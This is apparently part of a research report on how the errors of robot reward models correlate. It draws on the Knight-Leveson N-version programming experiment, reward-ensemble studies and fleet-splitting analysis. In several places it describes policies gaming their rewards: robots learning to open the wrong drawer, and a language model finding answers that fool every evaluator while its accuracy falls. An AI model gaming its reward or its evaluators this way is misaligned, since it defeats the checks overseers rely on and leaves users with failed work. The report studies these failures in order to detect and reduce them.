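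Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much this matters. Two of them had worked on earlier studies of monoculture, Garg with Kim and Raghavan with Kleinberg. They went back to the same two leaderboards with a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates the probability of a correct response as

Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Each answer option counted as an item, so a tempting wrong option was a hard item. Correlation beyond what this formula predicted was much lower than in the earlier work, and slightly negative for some pairs.

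This does not prove that the models are independent, because Jo and colleagues also show that a baseline with enough hidden factors can explain any pattern of agreement. The result also depends on which models are included, and a monoculture is difficult to detect in a dataset with few models from outside it. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess correlation, because a question that all of those models got wrong counted as hard. When they added other companies' models, they found that some of these questions were hard mainly for OpenAI's models, and the measured correlation rose.

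They conclude that the Helm data can't settle the question. They do find some monoculture on the Hugging Face leaderboard, because the models there cluster more by developer and family than by their strengths in particular subjects.

Kohli also allowed for difficulty, but found that it explained little. Sorting items into three levels of difficulty explained only about 7 per cent of the gap between the nine judges' majority verdict and what independent judges would achieve. Ten levels explained between 13 and 34 per cent, depending on the dataset. Kohli's result differs from that of Jo and colleagues partly because Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 people disagreed about an item, while Jo and colleagues inferred it from the models' own mistakes. An item that people find easy but every model gets wrong therefore counts as a shared flaw in Kohli's analysis, whereas Jo and colleagues'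 method may count it as a hard item.

The right baseline for a robot operator depends on the decision. To judge whether a second reward model would catch the first one's errors, the operator only needs to know how often both accept the same failure. Deciding what to change also requires knowing the cause. If the camera images do not show the gap in a refrigerator door, the operator needs another sensor. If the gap is visible but one family of VLMs tends to overlook it, a model from another family may help.

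### What is known about robot reward models

A literature search found no study that measures how strongly the errors of different robot reward models correlate on the same episodes. Robometer and RoboReward 4B were similar in failure detection when compared by their scores for whole tasks. Robometer and RoboReward 8B both made wrong-drawer failures more common in CriticHack, but models with similar average scores can still make errors on different attempts.

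*TrustRoboReward* (2026), which introduces a reward model of the same name, includes an example in which a robot has to put an onion in a pot but puts in an egg instead. The new model gives the attempt 1 out of 5, while the four models it is compared with appear to give it 4, 5, 5 and 5. The example was chosen to show the new model's advantage, so it does not indicate how often different models make the same mistake.

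CriticHack also provides evidence that reward models can err in different places. In the restricted experiments, which used 24 fixed noise patterns, Luo and colleagues compared Robometer with LIV, an older model that scores how well the final image matches the instruction. The table shows how many training runs clearly increased wrong-object failures.

| Task | Robometer | LIV |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the middle drawer | 5 of 5 | 0 of 6 |
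| Stacking a red cube, near-red decoy | 2 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Stacking a red cube, blue decoy | 0 of 5 | 4 of 4 |

In these tests, the two models never caused a clear increase in the same setting. But LIV was not a useful alternative, because none of its drawer runs clearly improved success, and training with it reduced success in all four runs with the blue decoy. A poor reward model may make different mistakes from a good one because it makes so many, which fits the finding that accurate language models are more alike. It is harder to find two accurate models that make mistakes on different attempts.

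The data for a first measurement of the overlap in the models' mistakes already exist. Lee and colleagues released the individual predictions of the 22 models in RoboRewardBench, along with the videos and prompts. A researcher could compare all 231 pairs of models across the 2,831 episodes without training a robot or running any of those models again. Robometer is not among the 22, so someone would have to run it on the videos to include it.

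Correlating the errors would repeat the problem with the forecasts, because a model can only err upwards when the correct mark is 1 and only downwards when it is 5. If all five marks were equally common, two models that picked marks at random would have an error correlation of 0.5. A better measure would be how often both models give a 5 when the correct mark is 1. If each did so for 10 per cent of those attempts and their errors were independent, both would do so for 1 per cent. If both did so for 6 per cent, the second model would accept 60 per cent of the failures that the first had wrongly accepted.

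The labels also need care, because a wrong label makes every model that judges the video correctly appear to make the same mistake. The RoboArena episodes are the best place to start because they have human scores. A researcher could also ask several people to score each video, as in Kohli's data, and use their disagreement to measure difficulty independently of the models.

Even a careful analysis would cover only the failures in the benchmark, and the failures that training makes common may be rare in any public collection. To find out whether a second reward model would reject these failures, a developer would have to score the policy's own attempts with both models and repeat the comparison as the policy changes.

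## Using several reward models instead of one: the Knight-Leveson experiment and reward ensembles

Before reward models existed, software engineers tried to make critical programs safer by having several teams write the same program. In this method, called N-version programming, the teams work from one specification without consulting each other. Every version then runs on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one in 1,000 inputs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail on the same input only about three times in a million.

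By the mid-1980s engineers were using separately written programs in aircraft and on railways. The Airbus A310 had two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish State Railways turned signals around Gothenburg red when its two programs disagreed. These designs relied on separate programs rarely making the same mistake. In 1986 Knight and Leveson published a test of that assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

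### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson asked nine students at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read up to 100 radar points, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program, because a single set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

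Next, Knight and Leveson ran every program on the same million random inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program and counted any difference as a failure. They estimated that a million inputs corresponded to about 20 years of real use.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was wrong on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One of the California programs failed on all 323 inputs where one of the Virginia programs failed, so it would have caught none of those failures if used as a check.

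Voting still helped. Groups of three versions failed on about 40 inputs in a million on average, compared with about 700 for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about one input in a million.

A very small correlation was enough to cause this. If two programs each fail with probability p, and r is the correlation between their failures, they fail together with probability

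p² + r · p(1 − p)

If two programs each fail with probability 0.0007 and their failures are independent, we should expect about 0.5 joint failures per million inputs. A correlation of only 0.02 between their failures adds 14 more. Two randomly chosen programs from the experiment failed together on about 13 inputs per million.

### Why separate programmers made the same mistakes

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared two angles by comparing their cosines. That works in exact arithmetic, but the cosines of 0 and 0.1 degrees differ by less than two millionths, so a computer with limited precision can treat the angles as equal. Other programmers had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, but forgot one of the two cases in which they do, an angle of 0 degrees or of 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another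 on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37.

Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the shared errors, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. In a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other programs.

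Two programs can fail together even when their faults are different. Some of the joint failures came from mistakes in unrelated parts of the code that happened to affect the same difficult inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined these failures in more detail in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. Similarly, a second reward model with a different architecture and different flaws could still accept the same failed attempt. One model might miss a raised lid because it compresses the image too much, and another because it doesn't use the frames after the gripper lets go.

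### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, where much of the work on N-version programming took place, and several former students rejected the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom process, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment, in which programmers removed 82 faults from six versions before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

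Knight and Leveson answered their critics around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They wrote that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults does not test whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make programs fail together, and that the UCLA team had not published the figures needed for a proper test. They added that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to write different programs.

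The critics' objection about scale was reasonable, since the programs had at most about 1,000 lines and Knight and Leveson themselves warned that their result might not extend to other applications. But a larger project led by NASA, which used a development method close to the one the critics recommended, also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. Knight and John Kelly, one of the critics, both co-wrote the project's paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). The project ran 20 versions on 921,000 inputs. Single versions failed on 0.6 per cent of them and groups of three on 0.02 per cent, so voting reduced failures about thirtyfold, which is useful but much less than independence would have achieved.

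Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers could not calculate the reliability of N-version programming by assuming that the versions fail independently. They did not conclude that the method was useless. Butler and Finelli add, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can establish independence for the most critical systems. American aviation rules in practice allow such systems at most one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

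Language models have made it easy to produce extra versions of a program, which has revived interest in N-version programming, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But versions written by one language model may well be more alike than those written by the students in the Knight-Leveson experiment, who were on opposite sides of the United States.

### Two reward models that must both approve

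An operator with several reward models can use them in two ways. In an ensemble, all of them score every attempt and one policy learns from the combined score, which can keep a scoring error out of training. In a split fleet, each group of robots runs a policy trained on a different reward model, which limits how many robots learn an error.

Take an ensemble of two models that each accept 10 per cent of failed attempts, and let an attempt count as a success only if both accept it. By the formula above, 1 per cent of failures slip through if the errors are independent. If their correlation is 0.6, the figure is

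0.1² + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.064

or 6.4 per cent. The second model then stops only 36 per cent of the first one's false positives, compared with 90 per cent if the errors were independent.

Adding more models may not help. For instance, a correlation of 0.6 would arise if every model wrongly accepted the same 6.25 per cent of failures and each independently accepted 4 per cent of the rest. A hundred such models would still all accept that 6.25 per cent, so the second model would already have provided nearly all the possible benefit. A policy trained on the approved attempts would then learn the failures that every model accepts.

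Reward ensembles have one advantage over N-version programs in an aircraft, because a training system can discard an attempt when its reward models disagree, while a flight computer often has to produce an answer. But discarding attempts wastes some useful practice. If each of two models independently rejects 10 per cent of real successes, the ensemble discards 19 per cent of them. This matters more if the discarded successes are mostly of one kind, such as slow, careful ones, because the policy will then train on too few of that kind.

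### What language-model experiments found

Researchers first studied reward ensembles in detail with language models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, with different random starting values and a different order of examples. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. The team compared three ways of combining the scores R₁ to R_k:

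- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance, so that disagreement lowers the reward

If three robot reward models scored an ajar door 5, 5 and 1, the mean would be 3.7 and the lowest score 1. With λ = 0.5, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues, the third method would give 1.9. But if all three models scored the door 5, every method would give 5.

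Coste and colleagues found that ensembles nearly always beat single reward models. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved performance by about 30 per cent, or 75 per cent if a quarter of the training labels were wrong. The two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation in this test, but taking the mean did when some labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. However, the wrong labels were random, so the five models had no consistent labelling error to learn.

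In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data, but they disagreed much more once a policy had trained against one of them. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked better than those whose members differed only in later training, and both worked better than single models.

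Some errors remained in every ensemble. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality, and chatbots overused stock answer formats. RoboReward 4B and Robometer start from the same pretrained model, so an ensemble of the two would lack the diversity in pretraining that helped most here, although their later training differs by more than a random seed.

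Such sharing is tempting because it lowers costs. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reported that one reward model with three separate scoring layers at the end performed about as well as three complete reward models. A robot company using this design would avoid running several large VLMs on every video. But the three layers would all receive the same processed image, so if the processing had lost the gap in a refrigerator door, none of them could detect it.

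### Agreement does not reveal a shared error

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the errors of an ensemble's members average out to zero, training approaches the best possible result as the ensemble grows, with a gap that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n for n members. But the ensemble keeps any mistaken preference that all its members share.

An operator cannot tell from the scores alone whether every reward model shares the same error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) writes each judge's score as the attempt's true quality plus that judge's error. Adding an amount to the quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. For example, if every reward model gives ajar doors three points too many, the scores are the same as if ajar doors deserved those points. The operator needs evidence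 from outside the ensemble to tell the two cases apart.

The shared error also becomes more harmful as a policy searches harder. When Afrin and Shihab let an ensemble choose the best of K answers, the amount by which the average score overstates the chosen answer's quality is, on average, at most

b + √(2v log K)

where b is a constant bias for the question and v describes the spread of the ensemble's remaining error. Averaging reduces the independent part of v but leaves the shared part. In tests with real reward models, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, ensembles of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges, and no clever weighting clearly beat the plain average.

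In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned mathematics from the verdicts of several evaluators. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising, because the model had found answers that fooled all the evaluators.

Choosing ensemble members for their differences helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou used their text-compression measure to pick ensembles of five language models. By majority vote, these ensembles gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable ensembles. They found little diversity to exploit, even among models from 20 providers.

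### Reward ensembles for robots

Robot researchers have used reward ensembles mainly to guide exploration. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), a flying robot receives a bonus when the reward models disagree, so it seeks out manoeuvres that they score differently. *UBP2* (2026) also uses reward-model uncertainty to guide exploration. This makes sense when new preference labels will soon correct the reward models. Without such labels, a disagreement bonus would encourage the robot to favour behaviour that the models score inconsistently, which is the opposite of the caution that Coste and colleagues recommend.

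No published experiment appears to have trained a robot on the combined scores of several VLM-based reward models to see which false positives survive. The results of Luo and colleagues allow a rough prediction for the drawer task. On the untrained policy's attempts, Robometer's scores averaged 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts, while RoboReward 8B's averaged 0.95 and 0.79. The mean of the two models' scores would be 0.78 for wrong-object failures and about 0.56 for all attempts. An ensemble that averaged these two models would still teach the robot to open the wrong drawer, according to the check that predicted the effects of training in CriticHack. The published averages are not enough to calculate the effect of giving the robot the lower of the two scores each time.

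Making one model stricter takes fewer resources than using several. *VLAW* (2026) describes a robot reward model, also built on Qwen3-VL 4B, that too often answered "yes" when asked whether a failed attempt had succeeded. The developers then accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives on 40 attempts they had labelled by hand. A stricter threshold removes doubtful cases, but a failure still passes if the model confidently scores it as a success.

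### Dividing the fleet

The reward models in a split fleet do not have to agree. The table compares a single model, a split fleet and ensembles of two models for 1,000 robots, when any one reward model has a 0.1 per cent chance of carrying a serious error that training passes on to the policy. In the ensembles, an error reaches the robots only if both models have it.

| Arrangement | Chance that a serious error reaches any robot | Robots usually affected | Average number affected |
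|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| Four independent models, 250 robots each | 0.4% | 250 | 1 |
| Ensemble of two, independent errors | 0.0001% | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Ensemble of two, correlation 0.6 | 0.06% | 1,000 | 0.6 |

Splitting the fleet among four reward models makes an incident four times as likely, but each incident usually affects a quarter as many robots, so the average number affected stays the same. An ensemble, which combines the models' scores, can lower that average, but any error left in the combined score still reaches every robot.

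The split protects less if the models have a common origin. If half of each model's 0.1 per cent risk comes from a flaw in a shared base model, there is still a 0.05 per cent chance that all 1,000 robots learn the same error. With four fully independent models, that chance would be one in a trillion.

### When smaller, more frequent failures are better

If the harm is proportional to the number of faulty robots, the operator has no reason to prefer either arrangement. Splitting helps when a large failure does more harm per robot than a small one. For example, an operator might have enough staff to take over the work of 300 robots. If 250 fail, the staff can do all their work, but if 1,000 fail, the work of 700 remains undone. On average, the work of 0.7 robots goes undone with the single model and about 0.001 with the split fleet, because two of its groups would have to fail together. A hospital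 that relies on robots to deliver medicines would have good reason to split its fleet.

Other harms come with every incident, whatever its size. A regulator might suspend the whole fleet after one group fails, as California barred all of Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after incidents that involved only a few of them. The operator would then face four times the risk of a suspension. Likewise, if a fault is so dangerous that even one robot with it could kill someone, preventing the error matters more than containing it.

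A split fleet also makes errors easier to find and repair. If one group's customers report twice as many spoiled groceries as other groups' customers, the operator knows which group to check. With a single policy, the operator can compare the fleet only with its own past performance. The operator of a split fleet can also install an unaffected group's policy on the affected robots, provided they have the same hardware.

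### What the extra models cost

The second-best reward model may be much worse than the best. In the toy-monkey test by Lee and colleagues, the success rate was 50 per cent with RoboReward's scores and 10 per cent with Gemini's, so a company that used each model for half its fleet would average 30 per cent. The company would accept this large loss of performance every day to guard against an error that might never occur.

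Each group also has less experience to learn from. With 250 robots per group this may hardly matter, but a fleet of 32 would have only eight per group. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, pooled practice on phone packaging reduced success with eight robots and raised it with 16. The groups could share their raw videos and have each reward model score all of them, which would take four times as much scoring. They should not share the pass marks, because a false positive from one model would then enter every group's training.

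Testing also becomes harder, because each of the four policies needs its own canary group and its own repairs. The trial described earlier needed about 300 kitchens to have a good chance of including a worn door seal. Four such trials would need 1,200 kitchens, more than the whole fleet has.

### Making several models from one dataset

Most companies have only one large collection of recordings. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask in *Monoculture Robust Learning* whether a developer can use one collection to train k accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. They study models that answer yes or no, such as a reward model that marks attempts as success or failure. If a model trained on a fresh dataset has probability q of being wrong about a case, k models trained on separate fresh datasets will all be wrong about it with probability qᵏ.

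Their first result is that, in the worst case, reducing the chance of a joint error to γ requires an amount of data that grows with log(1/γ), however many models the developer trains. This is because the models cannot learn about anything missing from the data they share. If one recording in 1,000 shows a refrigerator with a worn seal, a collection of 1,000 recordings has a 37 per cent chance of including none. The developer would need about 4,600 recordings to reduce that chance to 1 per cent and 9,200 to reduce it to 0.01 per cent.

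More models can help when the error comes from random choices during training and not from the data. A training method is replicable if, with its random choices fixed, two different datasets from the same source almost always lead to the same prediction. Let ρ be the chance that they lead to different predictions. Cohen and colleagues prove that if q is below one half, k runs on one dataset with new random choices will all be wrong with probability at most

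(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

This holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of datasets. With q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the bound is 0.3ᵏ, which falls below 1 per cent with four models. But making a method this replicable can require far more data, with the amount growing roughly in proportion to 1/ρ² or faster. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to give each model its own part of a larger dataset, unless the developer needs replicability for another reason.

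Even with a fixed amount of data, two weaker models can be safer than one strong one. For n examples and a class of rules with complexity d, two models trained on separate halves of the data have a joint error guaranteed to be at most proportional to d/n. A single model trained on all the data may have an error proportional to (d/n) log(n/d), which is larger when n is much greater than d. This guarantee assumes that the labels are correct and that one of the available rules fits them perfectly. If GPT-5 mini made the same labelling error throughout a collection of robot videos, both halves will contain it.

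Cohen and colleagues also analyse models that share a pretrained network. Suppose one such network in ten cannot distinguish a closed door from one slightly ajar, and the other nine always can. If two reward models used separately chosen networks, there would be a 1 per cent chance that both would miss the gap. If they shared one network, the chance would be 10 per cent, and repeating only the final training would not lower it.

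### Checks that can fail for different reasons

Knight and Leveson noted that hardware engineers, besides using separate designs, look for causes that could disable several parts at once and change the design to remove them. For reward models, the most obvious common cause of failure is the camera image, so a useful second check might rely on a different kind of sensor. A contact switch can register whether a door is shut, and a scale can tell one folded napkin from two. A force sensor in the gripper can detect a weak grasp before the object falls.

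Such a check need not be very accurate. If a cheap switch misses 30 per cent of ajar doors, and its errors are independent of the reward model's, the two together accept 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 per cent of failures. That is less than half the 6.4 per cent accepted by two more accurate judges whose errors had a correlation of 0.6.

However, a sensor may not be independent of the reward model. A magnetic switch that triggers when the door is still 5 mm from the frame would accept the same ajar doors as the camera. The developer has to test the sensor on the failures that the reward model accepts.

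The drawer experiment is the closest evidence that measurements of this kind help, because training on the simulator's completion signal did not clearly increase wrong-object failures. But that signal was perfect, unlike a real sensor, and it ignored everything except the middle drawer. Luo and colleagues also counted every attempt that pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, even if it opened the middle one too. The share of such attempts rose by 5.0 percentage points with the completion signal and by 15.7 points with Robometer's scores. A sensor on the target drawer doesn't measure what the robot does to the others, and a kitchen has too many objects to fit a sensor to each.

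People can notice such side effects. Lee and colleagues describe the mistakes of the leading VLMs they examined as simple and easy for humans to catch. But if people review only the attempts on which the reward models disagree, they will miss the errors that the models share. They should therefore also review a random sample of the attempts that every model accepted.

These samples can be small at first. If a policy succeeds half the time and an ensemble accepts 6.4 per cent of its failures, about 6 per cent of the accepted attempts are failures. A random sample of fifty accepted attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one failure. At half a minute each, one person could watch all fifty in 25 minutes.
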